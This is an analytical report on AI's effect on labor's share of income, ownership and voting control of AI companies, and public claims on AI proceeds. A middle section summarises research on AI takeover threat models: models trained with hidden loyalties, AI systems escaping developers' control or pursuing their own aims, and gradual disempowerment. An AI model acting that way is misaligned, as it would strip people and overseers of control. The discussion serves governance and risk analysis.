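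Trammell and Patel reach the same conclusion by looking at investment. Capital's share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% because new machines needed workers to run them, so building more machines raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. Once robots can run the machines, owners can keep investing without running short of workers, and capital's share approaches 100%. This matters more because few people own much capital. About 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022.

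Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot but disputes that it must reach 100%. Reaching 100% would require either that machines substitute perfectly for people in every task or that capital grow forever. Investors add capital only while its return covers wear, obsolescence and their own impatience, and that return usually falls as capital accumulates.

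Suppose, in the formula from the start of this section, that labor's share starts at 60%, σ is 1.5, capital earns 13.3% a year before wear, and investors stop adding capital when the return falls to 9%. Capital per worker then nearly triples and stops growing, and labor's share settles at about 51%. For capital to grow forever, σ would have to be above about 3.3. Trammell and Patel could reply that AI will keep making machines better and cheaper, which would keep the return up. But Albrecht points out that fast progress also makes last year's machines obsolete, so investors need a higher return to buy machines.

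Some kinds of work may also stay too expensive to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model, so that some physical bottleneck tasks are extremely costly or impossible for machines. The labor share then settles at a positive level instead of going to zero. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, data keep extending the range of tasks that machines can do. If machines only got better at tasks they already did, their output would become so cheap that capital's share would shrink to nothing, but the growing range of tasks outweighs this effect.

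Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question how soon any of this would happen. They cite a computer vision study, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but much work is already automated, and today's workers might lose from automating the rest. Scarce materials could also limit growth, in which case their owners would collect much of the income.

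### Work that only people can do

Thompson and colleagues also mention sport. People watch athletes because the athletes are human, so a faster robot would not replace them. If machines made everything else very cheap, people might spend most of their income on things that only other people can provide.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects people to spend the money AI saves them on what he calls the *relational sector*, where a person's involvement is part of the value, as in teaching, therapy, restaurants and craft. He compares this with the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the difference on other things. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made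 by a person, but only 21% to one made with AI.

Imas doesn't claim that labor's share will rise or even stay where it is, only that it won't shrink to zero. Trammell worked out a stronger version of the argument himself before rejecting it, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods they have and *L* the amount of human service. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but the benefit of each extra unit falls quickly. Prices follow the benefit of the last unit, so if everyone has one unit of human service, labor's share of spending is 12% when *K* is 2, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10. The machines get more and more productive, and nearly all income goes to human performers.

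Trammell doesn't believe this will happen, because things other than human services, such as natural beaches and patented products, can stay scarce too. People want some things, such as weapons and lawyers, in order to have more of them than a rival, so they may never have enough. They may also never have enough extra years of life. And human services take time to enjoy. Few people would watch a mediocre film even if it were free, and a concert may lose its audience if machines offer something much better to do that evening. He therefore thinks labor's share will probably approach zero, though he leaves open whether wages will rise or fall.

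Present-day evidence can't settle this dispute, because the answer depends on what rich people will want in a world that doesn't exist yet. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in those industries less than 0.6%, so human performance would have to become a vastly larger part of the economy to support a high labor share. But the relational sector also includes teachers and nurses, who far outnumber musicians.

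### A record low in the United States

American labor's share of income is the lowest on record by two official measures. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 52.7% of nonfarm business output, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It had been 52.8% the quarter before, according to the Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). The Commerce Department's measure, which divides employees' earnings by gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their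 Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

| Measure | Pay it counts | Income it divides by | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of nonfarm businesses | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Commerce Department | Employees' pay and benefits only | All income earned in the country | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
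| Prakken's correction | Same as the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Output of nonfarm businesses, minus taxes on production | No fall between 2022 and the first quarter of 2026 |

A self-employed plumber's earnings count partly as labor income in the first measure and not at all in the second. The Commerce Department's total also includes government, where nearly all income is pay, and the rental value of people's homes, where almost none is. So the levels of these measures aren't comparable, but they can still move together.

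Most of the fall in labor's share of U.S. income happened before companies could buy useful AI models. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that labor's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a peak of 66.2% in late 1960 and a range of mostly 54% to 57% since 2010. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

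Pay has continued to rise, though slowly. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour grew by 2.4% and inflation-adjusted pay per hour by 0.7%.

### Do tariffs explain the latest fall?

Prakken thinks the official figures are misleading because they count taxes on production, such as sales taxes and customs duties, as part of output. That money goes to neither workers nor owners, and the recent jump in tariffs has increased it. Suppose businesses sell goods for 100, of which 54 goes to pay and 10 to these taxes. Labor's share is 54% by the official method, or 60% of the 90 that workers and owners divide. If a new tariff adds 2 to both taxes and prices, the official share drops to 52.9%, but workers still get 60% of the 90 left after these taxes.

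With these taxes removed, Prakken finds that labor's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and has not fallen since ChatGPT came out. He published this in July 2026 using data through the first quarter, when the official share was 53.7%. The official share has since dropped by one percentage point.

Taxes probably can't account for that drop. If they made up about a tenth of output in the first quarter, they would have had to take another 1.7% of output within six months to leave the corrected share unchanged. That would be roughly $400 billion a year, more than all the customs duties the United States collected in 2025. Owners also received more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output, which exclude these taxes, rose by 18.7% over the year, while their labor costs per unit fell by 0.8%.

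Prakken's correction therefore seems right for the years up to early 2026 but insufficient afterwards. However, two quarters are a short period, and statisticians revise these figures. For example, they raised their estimate of annualized third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9% within weeks.

### Other reasons for the fall

Autor and Kausik list economists' main explanations for the longer decline in labor's share, including technology, globalization, market concentration, weaker unions and an aging population. Several could be true at once.

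One explanation for the fall in labor's share is globalization. Companies moved labor-intensive work abroad, so the work that stayed in the United States used relatively more capital. The economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that labor's share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports. They also found that about a third of the measured fall up to then came from how statisticians estimated the earnings of the self-employed, not from a real change.

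Market concentration can lower labor's share even if no company changes the share of its income it pays as wages. Suppose a large firm pays out 40% of its income as wages, its small rivals pay out 70%, and each side has half the market. Labor's share is 55%. If the large firm grows to 70% of the market, labor's share falls to 49%. A 2020 paper by Autor and four co-authors on "superstar firms" explains much of the American decline this way. Simcha Barkai argued the same year that the normal cost of capital had also fallen as a share of output, leaving a growing share of pure profit. If he is right, part of capital's measured gain is rent.

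AI is already adding to this kind of profit. At last quarter's rate, Nvidia's operating income would come to about $310 billion a year, or around 1% of all American income, and roughly half of that is new since last year. Some of Nvidia's sales are abroad, so its effect on the American figures is hard to measure. Reported profits in the rest of the AI boom are also temporarily high, because companies that buy chips spread the cost over several years. So AI may have lowered labor's share in 2026 without replacing many workers, by enlarging an industry that earns a lot and employs few people. If that is the main cause, the share could recover when spending on chips slows, whereas a fall caused by displacement would probably last longer.

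### Looking for AI's effect

A national average combines the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that happened in the same years, so researchers have compared places or workers with more and less exposure to AI.

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, used AI patents to compare European regions from 2000 onward. When a region's AI innovation doubled, its labor share fell by 0.5% to 1.6% of its level, mostly because high- and medium-skilled workers earned less. They estimate that AI reduced the labor share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points from an average of 52%. This direct estimate of AI's effect on labor's share is small. But patents show where companies invent AI rather than where they use it, and most of these patents came before chatbots.

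*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP to study employment in the United States. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline, and pay hardly changed. The decline could be the start of displacement. It could also partly reflect technology companies cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic, though it remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firm.

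The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found much less in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2% on either pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Workers said the tools saved them about 3% of their time. If all of that time had gone into extra output and pay had stayed the same, a labor share of 60% in those jobs would have fallen to about 58%. Nobody knows how much of the saved time went into extra output, since some may have gone into better work or longer breaks.

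## Does concentrated ownership of AI raise the risk of a takeover?

If labor's share of income keeps falling, the owners of AI will get richer compared with everyone else. Some researchers fear a worse outcome, in which a few people who control AI, or the AI systems themselves, seize lasting control over a society. Discussions often combine the two worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so its ratings don't distinguish experts who expect a takeover from those who expect only some very rich companies.

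*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated ownership alone isn't enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the owners' influence would become harmful and why the institutions that normally correct abuses would fail. Three possible explanations are that governments and firms might stop needing ordinary people, that a small group might become able to seize power without helpers, and that AI systems might escape their owners' control. All three depend on what the owners of AI companies control, which is less clear than it seems.

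### Income, votes and access

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Their stock gives them a combined claim on 28% of the profits but no vote on general matters.

Anthropic's seven founders, by contrast, have far more voting power than ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, says that a company belonging to the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. At the listing price, that is a little over 1% of the company each, or about 9% together. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them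 with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

The founders still can't choose the whole board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the chief executive of a health charity. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the arrangement. The trust's share doesn't expire, so the trust could end up more powerful than the founders.

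OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and owns a large stake in it, about 26% when the company restructured in October 2025. Microsoft had slightly more, about 27%, but only the nonprofit can appoint and remove directors, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes. The parent and the business are not very separate, because some people sit on both boards. The Foundation appointed the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY to both at the same time.

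At some other AI companies, one person holds most of the votes. Elon Musk has 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Public investors get shares with one vote each, while Musk owns nearly all of a class with ten, as investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) explains. His share of the equity was only about 42%, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, according to Weinberg and Pau's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (2026).

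| Company | Who has legal control | That party's share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders (50.1% of general votes) | About 9% |
| Anthropic | A trust (elects four of seven directors) | None |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation (appoints and removes directors) | About 26% in October 2025 |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk (85.1% of votes) | About 42% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg (over 50% of votes) | Under 15% |

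Legal control of a company is also different from control of its AI systems, meaning the ability to decide who can run a model, change its training or shut it down.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The board couldn't run the company without its staff, and Altman was back within five days.

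Engineers who can access a model's weights have some practical control over it, even if they own no shares in the company. Cloud companies also have some, because Anthropic and other developers rent their machines. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent that their shares don't give them, though there is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips has practical control of a copy.

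Stock-market filings describe income and shareholder votes in detail because investors need that information, but they don't have to list who inside the company can use an unreleased model or change its instructions. The public knows even less about OpenAI, which submitted its filing confidentially in June 2026 and had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

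### When governments stop needing taxpayers

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays from 2025, that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. If AI does most work more cheaply, the first reason disappears. Schools, for example, would no longer pay for themselves by producing better-paid taxpayers.

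Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40, and the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 10%. It collects 18 from workers and 4 from owners, so workers supply 82% of its revenue. Now suppose AI raises the country's income to 1,000 and labor's share falls to 10%. Workers earn 100, more than before, and pay 30 in tax, but owners pay 90. If every worker stopped paying tax, the government would still collect about four times its original revenue.

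Drago and Laine suggest watching government budgets for this change. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That is far below the 75% that oil supplies in Saudi Arabia, and also below the roughly 30% it supplies in Norway. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on predicting what AI will be able to do.

The comparison with oil comes from research on the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a weak example in the essays. It has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and very widespread poverty, but unmined minerals produce no income, and the World Bank blames the poverty on conflict and authoritarian rule.

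The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and the president's small circle kept the oil money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in his first years, which gave him a reason to win people over.

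Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could spot opponents early and use cheap drones against them. They expect autocracies with such AI to neglect their people, and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid that. For support, they cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

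Norway, the best-known case, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway shows that a state can live partly on rent and still serve its people. But it gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and its oil companies need workers. Even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers and officials. Oil states therefore can't show what a government would do if it needed hardly anybody.

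Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no sign that relying on oil and minerals produced dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep the income. If they are right, it matters whether the income from AI goes to a government or to private shareholders.

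Democracies also already spend heavily on people who bring in little money. Pensions and health care for the elderly are among the largest items in the American federal budget, and politicians rarely dare to cut them because older people vote. Losing economic value is therefore not enough to make a government neglect its citizens unless elections also stop working.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a takeover might happen without anyone planning it. They argue that the economy, the state and culture mostly serve people, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work and thought. AI could gradually remove that need. A firm that lets AI make its investment decisions could beat one that waits for a manager to check them, so competition would push firms to hand over more decisions.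 Companies that grow rich this way could then use their money to change laws and public opinion in their favor, which would make them richer still.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI. Some of them presumably represent hospitals, unions or publishers that want stricter rules, so the figure is evidence of how much is at stake but not of which side is winning.

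Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people get richer through shares or public payments, while more and more of the economy serves purposes they didn't choose. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities.

Concentrated ownership plays a smaller part in this argument than in Drago and Laine's. If every citizen owned an equal share of every AI company, the income could prevent poverty, but competition would still give the companies a reason to replace human decisions with faster ones, so people could still lose control.

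This is also mostly a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Firms do face competitive pressure, but there is little evidence so far that they have given up control irreversibly.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Overthrowing elections and courts takes people willing to help, just as upholding them does. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. The attempt collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

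A takeover usually needs the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection if machines did those jobs. They name three dangers. An organization's leaders might have a workforce of AI systems that obeys them rather than the law. Someone who trains a system might give it a hidden loyalty. Or a small group might have sole access to abilities that would help it seize power, such as planning or cyber operations far beyond anyone else's.

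*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly warns that automating key state functions could reduce the "human buy-in" that someone needs to take power. It also warns that automating AI research could greatly widen a company's lead. If a company six months ahead began to progress ten times as fast, it would make what used to be five years of progress in the next six months, while rivals that hadn't sped up would make only six months' worth. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing as showing that its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

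Ownership matters most for exclusive access, because whoever controls a developer decides who may use its best models. Voting control also lets a founder replace managers who object. For now, the founder would still need engineers, who could refuse, resign or tell the press. In 2023, OpenAI's employees prevailed over its board by threatening to leave, because the company needed them. If AI systems could do engineers' jobs, that threat would carry much less weight, and legal control of a company would come closer to practical control.

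A trust or foundation that appoints directors could stop a founder from misusing a model if it found out in time. Anthropic's arrangement at least divides power between two groups, whereas SpaceX has no comparable body. But changing who owns the companies would reduce only some of the danger, because an engineer or a foreign spy who owns nothing could build a hidden loyalty into a model, and a president doesn't need shares to order the army to use AI against opponents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against using AI to seize power, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities.

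Nobody is known to have attempted a coup that uses AI in place of people's cooperation. Failed coups are good evidence that this cooperation matters, but the claim that AI could replace enough of it is a forecast, and armies may keep people in the chain of command for their own reasons.

### Do fewer developers make AI systems easier to control?

A coup that relies on AI could also end with the AI in charge if it had aims of its own. A reply to a summary of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI systems they used to seize power and couldn't easily have people keep those systems in check.

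AI systems could also escape control without a coup, for example if a developer trained a very capable model badly and failed to notice. Whether concentrated ownership makes this more likely depends on how the number of developers affects the care they take and the world's ability to recover.

The main argument for having few developers is that they would race less. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much to spend on safety, and safety slows it down. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners helps a team more than skill does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic won't slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to act together, which fits this model.

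*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between countries raises the risk of losing control of AI and also the risk of war, because a country that expects a rival to overtake it may decide to attack first. Reducing the number of companies inside one country would do little about the race between countries.

Regulators can also inspect three companies more easily than thirty, though three very rich companies may have more influence over their regulators.

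The argument against having few developers is that a single mistake would matter more. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), so a fault in one company's service could cause failures at many firms at once. Many more firms build frontier models, but a model that few people use may not help much when the leading one fails.

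Suppose each AI developer has some chance of losing control of a system. If one does, other people may be able to contain the system, perhaps with the help of rival developers' models.

| Developers | Chance that each loses control | Chance that at least one does | Chance that nobody contains the system | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Five, all careful | 2% | 9.6% | 10% | 1.0% |
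| Five, racing | 4% | 18.5% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Five, but rivals' models don't help | 2% | 9.6% | 50% | 4.8% |

With five careful developers, the chance that someone loses control is nearly five times as high as with one, but the better chance of containment cancels this out. A single developer becomes the safer option if developers race or if rivals' models wouldn't help with containment. Nobody has measured how much racing adds to the risk or how much rivals' models would help, so confident claims that fewer developers would be safer, or more dangerous, go beyond the evidence.

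The example also treats the developers' mistakes as independent. But developers train their models on much the same web text, and some train on the output of each other's models. Several models could therefore have the same flaw, which would bring the risk from five developers closer to the risk from one.

### Slow adoption and competition

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will spread over decades, because organizations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes could cause serious harm. AI's small effects on pay and hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's release fit that view. Slow change would give voters and courts time to respond, which would mainly reduce the risk of a sudden seizure of power.

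Slow adoption is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument already assumes gradual change. The average firm's pace is also a poor guide to the risk of a coup, which would depend on how fast armies and security services adopt AI. They may move faster than hospitals or insurers when they fear that a rival state is ahead. An AI company could also automate its own research long before most offices change how they work.

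Competition between developers helps protect against a takeover by a small group with exclusive access to AI. A company that tried to use its models against the public would face people with open-weight models nearly as good. This protection would fail if the leader's advantage grew quickly, as it might with automated research. It also depends on outsiders having access to the strongest models.

But competition drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it can make developers less careful. Breaking up the largest AI companies could therefore make a coup harder but also make firms more likely to hand decisions to AI systems too soon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether people can hold those in charge to account.

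### The government as rival and owner

The strongest objection to the idea that a company could take over a country by itself is probably that AI companies have no armies. A government can tax them, seize their data centers or arrest their managers, even if the chief executive holds 85% of the company's votes.

A 2026 dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk. In March, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the label, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation. The conflict was serious enough to appear beside founder control in the headline of an article about Anthropic's filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami,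 2026). The company had far less force than the department and had to seek protection from another branch of the same state.

A government's power over AI depends partly on physical things, above all chips and data centers. These are hard to hide, but a government can still lose track of them. *The Closing Window* cites the case of a technology company's co-founder whom American prosecutors charged with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

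The state's monopoly of force also means that the people best placed to use AI to seize power may already be in government. They command the army and the police, and they wouldn't need to own a developer if they could order one to cooperate. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that AI can strengthen a government's control at the expense of its people's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of companies selling personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance, which gives both the companies and the state more power.

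Public ownership could increase the risk of a takeover. A government that owned the leading developer would have the army, the most capable AI and income that doesn't depend on taxpayers, a position close to that of the oil states that Andersen and Ross studied. The people running the developer might be more accountable than a founder if elections and courts worked well, but less so if they didn't. Norway limits this risk by investing its oil fund only abroad and capping its stake in any one company.

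Income from shares can be separated from voting rights, so the public could also have one without the other. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund as nonvoting shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill and other proposals for a public stake in AI have to specify who would vote the shares, if anyone. A fund with nonvoting stock would give politicians no new control over AI systems, but it would not reduce the founders' control either.

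## Does the collective origin of knowledge give the public a claim on the proceeds?

People who want the public to own part of the AI companies often argue that the public supplied the knowledge and should therefore share the income. In his *New York Times* article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders calls this knowledge "a public resource far more valuable than oil". He quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has also said that AI models learned from humanity's collective experience and knowledge. They roughly agree about where the knowledge came from, so the dispute is about whether anyone owes money for it.

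The argument is easier to examine in steps:

1. AI models get much of their worth from knowledge that society produced.
2. Nobody alive today earned most of that knowledge.
3. When someone makes money from a thing that nobody earned, everyone has a claim to a share.
4. So everyone has a claim to part of the income from AI models.

Sanders's version of the third step is that the public should share in the wealth that a public resource generates, a principle he calls simple. The conclusion depends on some such principle, because the first two steps show at most that a developer didn't create everything it sells. They don't establish who should get the money instead. Writers on property have argued for versions of the third step since the eighteenth century, beginning with land.

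### From land to knowledge

In *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. A farmer who clears a field owns the improvement but not the ground, so he owes the community a "ground-rent". Paine thought cultivation had made land ten times as valuable, which is presumably why he set the community's part at a tenth. He wanted to collect it from estates at death, and to pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. Rich people would get the money too, because Paine considered it "a right, and not a charity", which replaced an inheritance that everybody had lost.

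Paine treated man-made things differently from land. He thought equal shares in them were impossible, because people hadn't all contributed in the same proportion. But later in the pamphlet he argued that nobody could get rich alone on an island, so anyone with a fortune owes part of it to society. This argument doesn't depend on land, and it is closer to the one for a public claim on the proceeds of AI.

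The American reformer Henry George took up the land argument in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). The owner of an empty city lot gets richer while doing nothing, because other people build shops and houses around it. George wanted to tax away the rental value of land and leave buildings untaxed.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, applied similar reasoning to knowledge in a short essay on basic income in 2000. He argued that rich countries are rich mainly because of their "social capital", which is mostly stored knowledge, including skill at running organizations and governments. He estimated that it produced about 90% of income in a country like the United States, so he argued that a 90% tax could be defended on moral grounds as returning the money to its "real owners". He thought 70% would be enough. Half of that would pay for every existing government program, and the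 rest would give each inhabitant about $8,000 a year. Earners would keep 30%, about three times what Simon guessed they had earned on their own.

Alperovitz and Daly, in *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an excerpt from their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008), argue from history instead. Output per hour of work has grown about fifteenfold since 1870, although people are no cleverer and work no harder than they did then. They credit most of the increase to accumulated knowledge, the "generous and unearned gift of the past". They cite the economist Robert Solow, who attributed nearly 90% of productivity growth between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, and William Baumol, who credited innovation since 1870 with nearly 90% of current GDP. Dollars & Sense's *Unjust Deserts by Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly* places the book in the tradition of David Ricardo, who described rent as income that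 its recipient didn't create, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such income should go to society.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Solow's is for growth over forty years, and it includes every cause he couldn't measure. Simon's and Baumol's figures have the same problem as the value of training data. Losing the inherited knowledge might eliminate 90% of income, but all of it would disappear if nobody worked. The figures show how much today's incomes depend on the past, but not how to divide the income between the past and the people working now.

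Left-libertarian philosophers, such as Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, hold that each person fully owns herself but that natural resources belong to everyone, so anyone who takes more than an equal share owes something to the rest. Steiner also puts the estates of the dead into the common pool, because he thinks dead people can't have property rights. Van Parijs, the Belgian philosopher whose proposal Simon was discussing, saw Simon's idea of shared physical and intellectual resources as a more direct justification for a basic income.

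### What the Pope's encyclical adds

The Catholic principle of the *universal destination of goods* holds that God meant the earth's goods for everyone and that private property has to serve this purpose. Leo XIV (2026) applies it to technology in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, writing that when knowledge and technology stay in a few hands without adequate sharing, the result "contradicts the universal destination of goods". John Paul II had already written in 1991 that know-how was becoming as important a form of ownership as land.

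The principle is about what goods are for, not who made them, so it would apply equally to a machine that one person invented alone. Leo also wants fairness to shape how an economy produces wealth, not only how governments tax it afterwards. The Berggruen Institute's *Pope Leo* (2026) interprets this as support for giving everyone a stake in capital, a policy the institute favors. The encyclical's wording is compatible with that policy, but also with taxes and social insurance, which Leo mentions by name.

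### Every product rests on inherited knowledge

A baker depends on thousands of years of wheat breeding and on other people's recipes, but few people would say that the public should own half of the bakery. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* makes this objection to Sanders, arguing that if shared knowledge gives the public a claim on everything people create, the public also has a claim on the senator's three houses.

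Simon, Alperovitz and Daly would accept that conclusion, and the writer Jeremy Lent (2026) does so in *Most of the world's wealth belongs to all of us*. They think the baker owes something, and that an income tax is a reasonable way to collect it. This reply is consistent, but it undercuts Sanders's case for treating AI companies differently. A general income tax would apply to everyone, including AI companies, and nothing in Simon's reasoning would justify taking stock from AI companies but not from a bank with the same profits.

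Watson (2009), reviewing *Unjust Deserts*, denies that there is a debt. He argues that if past society produced the knowledge, then past society holds the claim, and we repay it by passing something on to our descendants. Sternberg (2010), in *The Knowledge Inheritance Theory of Distributive Justice*, adds that the theory greatly undervalues individual intellectual work and misunderstands what a gift is.

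The point about past society isn't very convincing. The Nation's *Spreading the Wealth* points out that Newton and Einstein can't collect, which leaves the state. When somebody dies without a will or relatives, the estate usually goes to the state rather than to the first person who finds it. The point about gifts is better. People who publish a proof generally want others to use it, and a reader who does so doesn't normally owe anyone for it.

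Anyone who wants to treat AI as a special case has to show how the model differs from the loaf of bread, and one possible difference is consent. Williams notes that a film producer could at least talk to Arthur Conan Doyle's estate, but nobody could poll everyone who has ever written for the internet. *Can AI be Consentful?* describes a hypothetical medical AI that is trained on patient records from public hospitals in poorer areas and then used in private clinics, so that richer people get better care from data whose privacy risk fell on the public hospitals' patients.

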